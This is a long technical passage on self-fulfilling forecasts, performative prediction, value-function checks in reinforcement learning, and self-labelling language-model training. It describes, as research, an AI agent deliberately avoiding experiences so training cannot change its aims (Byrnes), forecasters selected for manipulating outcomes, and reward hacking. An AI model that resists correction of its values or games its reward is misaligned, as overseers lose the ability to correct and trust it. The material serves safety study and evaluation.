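In both cases so far, the forecast determined what the system observed but did not change the facts. A forecast can also influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank forecasts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

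They describe a predictive model by its parameters $\theta$ and write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model to make decisions. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one case. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,\right]$$

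A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,\right]$$

A model is optimal if it performs best when each model is tested on the data its own use produces. Stability only requires a model to perform better than the others on the data it produced itself, even though another model would have produced different data. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh records gets the same model back.

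Suppose the default rate for a group of similar borrowers is 0.1 plus 0.5 times the forecast. A bank that starts with a forecast of zero sees a default rate of 0.1 and retrains to match it. As the bank keeps retraining, the default rate rises to 0.15, 0.175 and then 0.1875. The forecasts approach 0.2, where the forecast and the default rate agree. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0.4 instead, its forecasts fall to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and approach the same point.

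| Forecast | Default rate it produces | Forecast minus rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.22 |

The forecast of 0.2 is the only stable one, and it is calibrated, meaning that the outcome occurs as often as forecast. But a forecast of zero would have halved the number of defaults. It would also have had a lower squared error, because rarer defaults are easier to predict. Zero is therefore the performatively optimal forecast, even though it is too low by 0.1. A check that compares forecasts with outcomes would pass 0.2 and reject zero.

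This does not mean that the bank should publish a false forecast. The forecast raises defaults only because the bank charges more when the forecast is higher. If the bank charged everyone the interest rate it sets for a forecast of zero, 10% would default and a forecast of 0.1 would be accurate, so the forecast of 0.2 partly reflects the bank's own pricing.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The data must not react too strongly to the model: a change of one unit in the parameters moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, its sensitivity. The slope of the loss must change gradually, at a rate of at most $\beta$, as the parameters or the data change. And the loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\mu$. Retraining then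 converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\mu$. In the bank example, with squared error, $\mu$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, as in the numbers above.

They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. No forecast can be right, and with retraining the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Traffic forecasts can behave a little like this when drivers crowd onto a road because an app shows it as clear.

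A further theorem limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one, but the limit can be too loose to guarantee that the stable model is nearly as good. For the bank, the limit is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual gap is 0.2. And the theorem concerns the loss of the forecasts, which may have little to do with how borrowers fare.

Neural networks generally lack the convexity that the convergence theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes the data as a response to the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to how people react, since a borrower responds to an interest rate and never sees the network's weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when every condition is met, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, and developers stop when the changes become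 small. Small changes are a sign of stability, but they are not evidence that the model stopped at a good point.

Outside influences can make retraining settle more easily. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let part of the data come from a source that the model does not affect. If that source always supplies at least half of the data, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity to the model in the rest. But when outside conditions change, the stable model changes too, so retraining has to keep adjusting.

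Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what happens when a model's influence is strong. His example is a video platform that forecasts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high forecasts. The average watch time is a fixed part $s$, which reflects the quality of the video, plus $b$ times the forecast. Retraining by least squares then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

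where $\delta$ is a penalty on large forecasts that the developer can choose. Without the penalty, retraining converges only if $b$ is between −1 and 1. With $b = 1.5$ the forecasts would grow without limit, but a penalty of $\delta = 1$ makes them settle at $2s$. These forecasts are no longer accurate, but they are proportional to quality, so they still rank the videos correctly.

The ranking depends on $b$ being the same for every video. Hardt also works out the case where $b$ differs, in which accurate forecasts can rank a worse video above a better one. Suppose one video has quality 1 and $b = 0.5$, and another has quality 0.6 and $b = 0.8$, because promotion does more for it. Without a penalty, the stable forecast is $s/(1-b)$, which is 2 for the better video and 3 for the worse one. Both forecasts match the watch time that follows, and the platform keeps promoting the worse video.

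### Accurate models that harm patients

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. When a model forecasts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. When a model forecasts that a patient will be readmitted, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission, which makes the forecast self-negating. The first kind of model scores higher on standard measures of accuracy.

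Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues make this precise in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2025). They distinguish two standard measures of a model's performance. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. It is usually reported as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not, with ties counting half. Calibration is whether the forecast probabilities match the observed rates.

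Suppose half of a hospital's cancer patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. The hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy, and 70% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for a year. A model trained on these records forecasts the same rates. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose forecast is below 50%, to spare them the burden of treatment. But radiotherapy was helping the patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them survive for a year without it.

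The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the groups, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors. A hospital that monitors only discrimination would count this change as a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues characterise a set of models that behave like this, harming a group of patients while their discrimination stays as good after deployment as it was before.

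The change does show up in calibration here, since the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, however, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. If the same forecasts match outcomes under both the old and new treatment policies, the new policy has not changed the average outcome among patients who get the same forecast, though some may have gained and others lost by the same amount. A model that improves care must therefore lose calibration for some group of patients. If a readmission model forecasts 30% and the extra care it triggers lowers the rate to 15%, the model is miscalibrated because the care worked.

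So a loss of calibration after deployment shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was for better or worse. The usual response is to retrain the model without finding out. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model forecasts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital still withholds treatment, and 20% of them survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable. But as with the complaints system that never refers, the harm can't be detected from the new records, because they contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. Detecting it would require the old records or a trial that treats some of these patients again.

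### Self-confirming forecasts as a problem for AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have discussed the same loop for systems that would be much better at forecasting and more influential. Stuart Armstrong stated the basic concern in the title of a 2019 essay, *Self-Confirming Predictions Can Be Arbitrarily Bad*. A self-confirming forecast matches what happens after people hear it, but the result may still be bad. If several forecasts would confirm themselves, accuracy alone does not favour the one people would want.

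A system's initial forecast can determine which self-confirming forecast it reaches through retraining. Suppose a bank extends a loan only if the forecast default rate is below 0.3. In one group of customers, 10% default if the bank extends their loans and 95% default if it refuses. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.95 are both calibrated and stable. A bank that starts with a forecast of 0.2 and retrains will end up at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.4 will end up at 0.95. Retraining fits the model to the latest records without accounting for the model's influence on them.

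Now suppose the bank runs different versions of the model at different branches and keeps the one with the lowest average squared error. The version that forecasts 0.1 has an error of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the version that forecasts 0.95 has an error of $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The bank keeps the version that ruins its customers, because near-certain ruin is easier to predict. This procedure selects a forecast because of the outcome it produces, although no part of the system plans anything. An outside auditor who saw only the final forecasts and outcomes could not tell how they came about.

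In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters disagree about whether a machine trained only to predict accurately would come to manipulate events. One argument that it would not is that ordinary training nudges each prediction towards what happened and never compares the worlds that different predictions would have caused. The opposing argument compares a learning system to a prediction market, where a trader who can influence an event profits by betting on it and then bringing it about. Competing parts inside a large model might gain influence over its output in a similar way. This mechanism is possible, but a story cannot establish how often training produces it.

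David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether programs trained only for immediate reward might still act to improve their future conditions in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their simplest test, a program chooses at each step between a higher reward now and an action that slightly lowers the current reward but raises the next one. Its training objective counts only the current reward, so it should take the higher reward now. This could change when the researchers added an outer training loop that compares several programs over longer stretches and copies the more successful ones. The outer loop favoured programs that improved their own future conditions, even though the inner objective did not reward this. Q-learning with no weight on future rewards also sacrificed immediate reward for later reward in some runs.

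Their remedy is to move the programs between environments regularly, so that one program's investment benefits another. This works when the benefit arrives later, but it would not help with the loans, where a forecast changes the outcome that the bank uses to score it.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Another approach is to change how the forecaster is scored. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who cannot affect the outcome get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. Squared error is proper, but Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues show in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) that the guarantee generally fails once forecasts influence outcomes. In the earlier bank example, a forecast $f$ leads to a default rate of $0.1 + 0.5f$ and an expected squared error of $0.1 + 0.3f$. A forecaster who wants the lowest error therefore reports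 zero, even though they know that 10% of borrowers will then default.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecaster's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a self-confirming forecast. In the bank example, with $y = 1$ for a default and $y = 0$ otherwise, one such rule pays

$$e^{kf}\,[\,1 + k\,(y - f)\,]$$

The best report is then $0.2 + 1/k$, or 0.21 for $k = 100$. The drawback is that, with that $k$, the payments at high forecasts are dozens of orders of magnitude larger than those at low ones. They prove that no scoring rule achieves this in general when there are three or more possible outcomes.

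Such a rule would make the forecaster honest about what will happen after the forecast, but it would not address Armstrong's concern, because the honest forecast of 0.2 still leads to twice as many defaults as a forecast of zero. Armstrong has proposed a design that removes the influence, which he calls a counterfactual oracle. The operators erase a random share of the forecasts before anyone reads them and train the system only on those cases. If borrowers without a forecast pay the standard rate and 10% of them default, the system learns to forecast 0.1, and it gains nothing by influencing what readers do.

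Its forecasts then estimate what would happen if nobody saw them. When the bank acts on the forecast of 0.1, 15% of borrowers default. The design also needs enough cases in which people do without the forecast, which may be hard to justify in a hospital. However, the cases with erased forecasts would provide a comparison group for measuring how much the forecasts change outcomes.

### States that an agent avoids on purpose

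The complaints system avoids referring because it expects little from doing so. A more capable agent might instead avoid a state because it expects the reward there to change what it wants. Steven Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). For example, he has never smoked, because he might well find it rewarding and does not want to become addicted.

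Byrnes considers a hypothetical future AI that learns by TD or a similar method and whose learned value function acts as its desires. Training normally moves those desires towards the reward function. If the agent understands this, and its present desires concern the distant future, it has a reason to avoid experiences that would change them. Avoiding those experiences could protect aims that the developers like from a flawed reward, but it could equally protect a mistake from correction. The agent's records would look much the same either way, with no data from the states it avoided.

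Byrnes considers this kind of self-protection a very strong default, but not inevitable. An agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek change, as people often welcome how their outlook changes with age. It may also want to prevent the change but be unable to.

Avoidance also works only if the agent can recognise the dangerous states and function without entering them. Suppose people rate an assistant's answers and give slightly higher ratings to flattery. The reward then departs slightly from honest help in almost every conversation, so the agent has no separate set of states to avoid, and ordinary training keeps pulling its values towards the reward. If developers instead select whole policies by their total reward, an agent that gives up reward to protect its aims risks being rejected in favour of one that does not, so it might preserve its aims better by collecting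 the reward.

A forecast can also block its own correction when the learner has no foresight. Byrnes discusses the fear of spiders as an example of what the writer Scott Alexander called a trapped prior. In Byrnes's account, part of the brain predicts a fear reaction, and the prediction can set off that reaction. A harmless garden spider then causes fear, which confirms the prediction, so thousands of encounters may leave it unchanged. Carefully designed exposure therapy may be necessary to break the loop. Unlike the complaints system, a person with this fear has plenty of data, but the prediction has biased all of it.

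Random exploration, the standard remedy for missing data, does little against deliberate avoidance because it tries unusual actions only in the states that the agent reaches. If an agent acts at random 1% of the time, and reaching a state takes five particular actions in a row that it would not normally choose, each attempt has at most a one in ten billion chance of getting there. Developers can start the agent in such a state, but only if they know which states it has been avoiding.

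## Checking a value function during training

Most teams already log the TD error, but in the complaints system that log shows no problem. The system closes every case, predicts 0.5 and receives 0.5, so every logged TD error is zero even though its estimate for referring a case is 0.54 too low.

A referral might not expose the fault. Suppose an employee refers one case by hand. The first step brings no reward and leads to a state that the system values at 0.4, so the target is 0.36. The system's estimate for referring is also 0.36, so the TD error is again zero. The error appears only one step later, when the follow-up state gives a reward of 1 instead of the predicted 0.4. If another department handles follow-ups and keeps its own records, the log won't show the error.

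### How errors cancel

Fujimoto and colleagues explain this with an identity. If $\Delta$ is the value error and the Bellman error $\epsilon$ is the estimate minus its expected target, then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\Delta(s',a')\,\right]$$

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the errors. For referring, the result is $-0.54 - 0.9 \times (-0.6) = 0$.

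Errors in the same direction therefore offset each other in the Bellman error, especially when the discount factor is close to 1. If every estimate is too high by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the Bellman error is $100 - 99 = 1$ everywhere. A value function whose estimates are off by 1, up or down at random, also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although it is a hundred times more accurate. In general, on the states and actions that the policy reaches, the average absolute error in the value estimates is between $1/(1+\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average absolute Bellman error. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is between about one half and 100 times.

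Even this loose guarantee needs data on every state-action pair the policy would reach. If one is missing, a value function can have zero Bellman error on every record and still have an arbitrarily large value error, because no record constrains the missing pair's value. If the follow-up records were missing, any estimate $v$ for the follow-up state would look consistent with an estimate of $0.9v$ for referring.

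### Low Bellman error, high value error

To see whether this happens in ordinary training, Fujimoto and colleagues used three methods to estimate the value of a fixed, well-trained policy for each of five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the network to shrink the TD errors directly, so it can move the prediction and the target towards each other. Fitted Q-evaluation moves only the prediction, towards a target from a slowly updated copy of the network. The Monte Carlo method fits the network to observed returns. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so one long run from a state-action pair gave that pair's true value almost exactly.

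With a million steps of the policy's own data, Bellman residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and usually the highest value error. The mismatch was worse when the data came from a noisier version of the policy. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with value error as a share of the average true value:

| Random actions in the data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Value error |
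|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets, but the researchers left out several runs on one robot in which the estimates diverged.

Missing data cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, the training data were a single complete run of 1,000 steps, with nothing relevant left out. For the HalfCheetah robot, ranking the methods by average Bellman error gave the opposite order to ranking them by value error. Residual minimisation had a Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.4, compared with 0.76 and 8.9 for fitted Q-evaluation and 2.76 and 2.75 for Monte Carlo.

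Among value functions trained by the same method, a larger Bellman error generally went with a larger value error when both were measured on data from the policy under evaluation. The correlation was at least 0.7 in nine of ten combinations of robot and method. On data from a noisy policy, it fell as low as −0.90. A team can therefore use the Bellman error to compare two runs of one program on fresh data from the current policy, but it is not a reliable way to choose between methods or to judge a value function on old logs.

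This may explain a seemingly contrary result. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor performance of agents that learn from little data to high TD error on held-out transitions. It also reports that choosing among training variants by held-out TD error worked across simulated control tasks. But the agents collected their data by acting, which probably kept that data fairly close to the current policy, and the variants were judged by how well the agents performed, not how accurate their values were.

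Held-out TD error can also rise when the forecasts have not worsened. According to *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), fitting the training data and then refreshing the target network can shift the targets for transitions outside the training data, so the held-out error may rise with every update.

Teams that compare logs should also check that they recorded the same version of the temporal difference error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two versions. One is the gap between target and prediction, and the other is the change in the prediction after an update, divided by the step size. They are equal when values are stored in a table, but not when a network computes them. In the earlier two-state example, where the second state's estimate is $2w$, the gap at that state is $-0.2w$ and the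 rescaled change is $-0.8w$. Both reach zero when learning settles, even if the solution is bad.

### Comparing forecasts with complete returns

The most direct check is to freeze the value function, run the policy it is meant to evaluate for complete episodes, and compare each prediction with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.

The errors need to keep their signs, so that chance misses around a correct forecast cancel out. They also need separate averages for each action and each kind of state. Suppose one follow-up in ten fails, so that referring is worth 0.81, but the system still estimates 0.36. With random referrals in 1% of 10,000 cases, the average error is only −0.0045 across all cases but about −0.45 for the 100 referrals, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05. Even ten referrals would give an interval of about ±0.17, which is narrow enough to show a large underestimate.

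When episodes are long, the confidence interval should be computed with each episode as one observation. An episode of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 forecasts, but neighbouring forecasts are compared with almost the same rewards, so counting them as independent makes the interval far too narrow.

Comparing value estimates with logged returns takes little extra work when episodes are short and the system is already running. It is slow when outcomes take months, and it needs many episodes when returns vary a lot. It also gives false alarms when the returns come from a different policy than the one whose value is being estimated. For example, Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best action, but random exploration lowers the logged returns.

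Time limits cause another false alarm. Suppose a task pays 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the simulator stops after 1,000 steps, although the task would go on. The true value is 100 at every step. At step 950, only 50 rewards remain, with a discounted total of 39.5, so a correct forecast of 100 looks 60.5 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this by running a fresh 1,000 steps from every state they tested.

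The check doesn't cover actions the policy doesn't take, so a report on the complaints system's accuracy should include an empty row for referring rather than omit it.

### When the return is cut short

It is tempting to solve the time-limit problem by observing some rewards and filling in the rest with the value function's own estimate. But this brings bootstrapping back into the check. After $n$ observed rewards, the measured error is the true error minus $\gamma^n$ times the error at the point where the observation stopped. If every estimate is too high by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the check would show:

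| Rewards observed | Measured error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 99.3 |

In the complaints system, a check that uses one observed reward misses the error in the value of referring, while a check that uses two detects all of it. The number of observed rewards matters here because the uncorrected error is exactly one step away.

Sometimes complete returns are not available because the records come from another policy. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) propose a check for this case in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They group states with the same forecast and compare that forecast with the group's average one-step target, corrected for the difference between policies. A value function that passes in every group is Bellman calibrated.

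They call this a "minimal reliability requirement" and do not claim that it guarantees accuracy. The target still contains the next estimate, so a uniform error of 100 again shows up as 1. Errors can also cancel within a group. One version of the complaints system stores a single estimate of 0.33 for follow-up states and reopened files. That forecast is perfectly calibrated on the system's own records but is 0.67 too low for every follow-up state. Someone who grouped the cases by origin would see the error immediately, but the system's description omits their origin.

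The method's advantage is its simple repair. A team fits a curve that converts old forecasts to new ones, recomputes the targets with the new forecasts, and repeats. With enough data on the right states, this would remove the uniform error of 100, but each round removes only 1% of the remaining error, so reducing it to 1 takes about 460 rounds. No such curve can separate follow-up states from reopened files, because both have the same old forecast.

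### Restarting from states the policy avoids

A simulator can fill the empty rows. The team places the agent in a state it rarely visits, forces each action in turn, and lets the policy continue to the end of the episode. States to try include those in earlier policies' records and those just off the usual path.

Checking a value function by simulation can take a lot of computation. Fujimoto and colleagues scored each value function on 1,000 state-action pairs and ran 1,000 steps from each pair. That came to a million steps per value function, as many as in the training data. Their simulator was deterministic, so one run per pair was enough. If outcomes were random, each pair would need many runs.

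A restart can raise a false alarm if it creates a situation that could never occur, such as a robot in an impossible posture, because a bad forecast there does no harm. It also measures values in the simulator, so it misses any error that the simulator shares with the value function. Somebody also has to think of the state before it can be tested. The complaints office has no simulator of what happens to people after a referral, so its staff would have to refer some real cases.

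### Comparing several estimators

When neither returns nor restarts are available, a team can train several value functions from different random starting weights and see where their predictions differ. Training five networks takes about five times as much compute as training one, though sharing layers reduces this.

Disagreement between value networks usually appears where the data are thin. Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of Atari agents on identical data but with different starting weights. The two agents' values were similar for the actions usually taken by the agent that generated the data, but less similar for other actions. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

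Much of that disagreement may be harmless. In the game *Pong*, the choice of action often has no lasting effect, so two estimators can rank nearly equal actions differently without either being far wrong. A team can filter out such cases by checking how much the estimated values differ between actions, as well as which action each estimator ranks highest.

Agreement between value estimators is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the estimators can share an error. Estimator $i$ has error $c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all the estimators and $u_i$ is specific to that one. The difference between two estimators is $u_i - u_j$, because $c$ cancels. Averaging more estimators shrinks the $u_i$ part of the error but leaves $c$ unchanged.

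Separately trained systems can share an error for ordinary reasons. If five complaints systems each store a single estimate for both follow-up states and reopened files, and learn from the same records, all five settle at 0.33 whatever their initial estimates, and all are wrong by 0.67. Networks can also share a tendency to extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that this tendency can be independent of the starting weights and can persist after more training on the same data.

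It therefore helps to vary more than the starting weights. One estimator could learn from observed returns and another from bootstrapped targets, or each could use a different description of the state. In the complaints example, an estimator that learned from observed returns and kept a separate entry for referring would value referring at 0.9, while the five estimators that agree value it at 0.29. However, no mix of methods can supply outcomes missing from all of their data.

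### An early warning for runaway estimates

In offline Q-learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset, value estimates sometimes grow without limit. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) derives a measure that can predict this growth. The measure comes from a direct analysis of how the TD errors change, unlike the spike ratio or the count of repeated actions.

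The idea is to compare how far an update moves a prediction with how far it moves the target. For a small update on a state-action pair $x$, let $G(x,x)$ be the effect on its own value and $G(x^*,x)$ the effect on the value of $x^*$, the pair that supplies the target. If $\gamma\,G(x^*,x)$ is larger than $G(x,x)$, the target moves away faster than the prediction approaches it. For a whole dataset, these effects form the matrix

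$$A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

where $X$ contains the recorded pairs and $X^*$ the pairs that supply their targets. The self-excitation measure, SEEM, is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which gives the growth rate of the fastest-growing pattern of TD errors. A positive value predicts divergence.

In the earlier two-state example, an update on the move from the first state to the second shifts the second state's estimate twice as far as the first's, so the measure is $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates grow by 8% per update, as before.

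Yue and colleagues tested the measure on standard offline robot tasks. When they varied the discount factor, the runs where the measure was positive were the ones whose value estimates eventually passed a million. In one run with a two-layer network, they fitted a line to data from steps 450 to 500 and predicted that the estimates would become infinite at about step 605. Training collapsed at about that step. They traced the problem to networks that gave very high values to extreme actions far from the data. LayerNorm, which normalises the signals inside each layer, kept the measure low and the estimates stable, while two other common remedies, weight decay and dropout, did not.

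The calculation needs an entry for every pair of transitions, so for a large archive a team would have to use a sample, which could miss the transitions that drive the growth. The theory also assumes that the policy and the pattern of effects have stabilized, which happened in these experiments for reasons the researchers do not fully understand. It leaves out slowly updated target networks and constraints that keep the policy near the data. In a program that uses them, a positive value is a reason to investigate, but the theorem doesn't establish that the estimates will diverge. The analysis does not extend to agents that keep collecting new data.

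A negative measure rules out runaway growth, but the estimate can still be wrong. In the earlier example, where a reward raised its own forecast, an update moved the prediction and the next state's value by the same amount. The measure there is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so the estimate converges, but to 10 when the true value is 1. For a table that contains only closed complaints, the measure is −1 and the value of referring is never corrected.

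### Training a passive copy

The design Ostrovski and colleagues used to separate the two loops can also test a system's data. A team trains a second, passive learner on all the data the active learner collects, then has each learner act in its own test episodes. If the passive learner does much worse, the data alone do not determine the values accurately enough to act on, and the active learner depends on correcting itself as it learns.

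In a stricter version, Ostrovski and colleagues stopped training an Atari agent, let it keep playing to supply data, and continued training a copy that started with the same weights. The copy's play deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games, even when it only had to learn the values of the frozen agent's policy, and even when it learned them from observed returns without bootstrapping. Its forecasts were accurate for the usual actions but poor for rare ones, and because it chose the action with the highest forecast, it sometimes chose a rare action that it overrated. Its average accuracy over all the data would still have looked good throughout.

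The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the copy's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. It also helped when the active agent took more random actions, but more training on the same data made things worse. So if the gap is large, freezing the data or cutting exploration is risky, even when the training record is good.

The test requires a second network and many test episodes. In these experiments, each agent played 500,000 test steps for every million training steps. A gap can also be a false alarm, because the active system may still play well.

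The test can miss an error that both learners share. If two complaints systems start with the same low estimate for referring, both close every case and the test shows no gap. But if the passive one starts with an estimate of 0.7, no record changes it. In its own tests it refers cases and earns 0.9 for each, while the active one earns 0.5. A passive learner that does better than its partner is therefore also worth investigating, because the active system may be avoiding something good.

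### A safeguard that depends on the value function

Some training methods use the value function to decide which data to learn from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes one meant to reduce reward hacking, in which a program earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. When a new transition brings a surprising reward, the program trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the transition and one without. It then scores both policies with its current reward model and value function, and discards the transition if including it lowers the score.

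In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. The method needs initial data without reward hacking. In one grid world, when it lacked such data, it did no better than the ordinary agent, but 300 steps of initial training were enough in every run.

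Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the score. If the score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return for both policies, the program rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. The factor of two is there because one score can be too high while the other is too low. The score adds up $n$ predicted rewards and then uses the learned value function for the rest. If the simulated steps are accurate, its error is at most

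$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 10, the bound is about 4.3 for $n = 100$ and 1.1 for $n = 500$. The short version relies heavily on the value function that the safeguard is supposed to protect. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the real errors may partly cancel because the same evaluator scores both copies, but they acknowledge that a miscalibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

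Suppose, for example, that the complaints system's reward model also predicts 0.4 for the follow-up state. An employee refers a case and the follow-up pays 1, which is surprising enough to trigger a check. The copy that learns from this record would start referring cases. The frozen evaluator scores that policy at $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ and the policy of closing everything at 0.5, so the program discards the record. This does not violate the guarantee. The score for referring is off by 0.54, so the guarantee covers only changes larger than 1.08, and referring would gain 0.4. Before installing such a safeguard, the office would need a process that the safeguard cannot filter to collect complete returns from some referrals and compare them with the forecasts.

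## Checking language models that label their own training data

The checks on a value function compare its estimates with rewards from outside the program. Some language models now train without these outside rewards. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a developer gives the model a set of problems without answers. The model writes many solutions to each problem, typically 16 to 64, and the training program counts their final answers. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, a training label produced by the model itself. Solutions with this answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

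The method relies on a vote being more accurate than a single answer. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers vary widely, the correct answer will almost always win the vote.

In majority voting, as in TD learning, the learner supplies its own target. Each problem ends when the model answers it, so an error cannot travel back from later states, but it can still spread between problems because they all share the same weights. Majority voting also has less to correct its errors, because a majority answer contains no outside information, whereas a TD target contains at least one observed reward. Comparing forecasts with complete returns does not reveal these errors, since the returns only measure agreement with the majority.

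### How a wrong majority grows

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and something else 10% of the time. A typical vote of ten is five for the wrong answer, four for the correct one and one for something else. The five wrong solutions earn a reward of 1 and the four correct ones earn nothing. If each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, and the wrong answer keeps winning, the shares change as follows:

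| Updates | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Chance that the correct answer wins a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 60% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 69% | 25% | almost none |
| 5 | 88% | 9% | almost none |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | almost none |

The average reward equals the majority's share of the votes, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.98 while accuracy on this problem falls from 40% to 1%.

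The outcome depends heavily on early luck. If the correct answer wins the first vote, the same update raises its share to 50% and lowers the wrong answer's share to 42%, so the correct answer is more likely to win the next vote.

### When reward rises and accuracy collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on its own majority answers. At each training step, the model generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The researchers tested it on separate competition problems and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers.

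On two of three training sets, the self-trained model did about as well as the copy. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On that set, the self-trained model at first improved as fast as the copy and roughly doubled its original accuracy, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model also collapsed on one of the other two sets when training continued beyond two passes through the problems.

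The collapse on DAPO coincided with a jump in the self-assigned reward. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every problem, along with incoherent text. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward because the solutions always agree. At the same point, the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model, a shift that a team can measure without labels.

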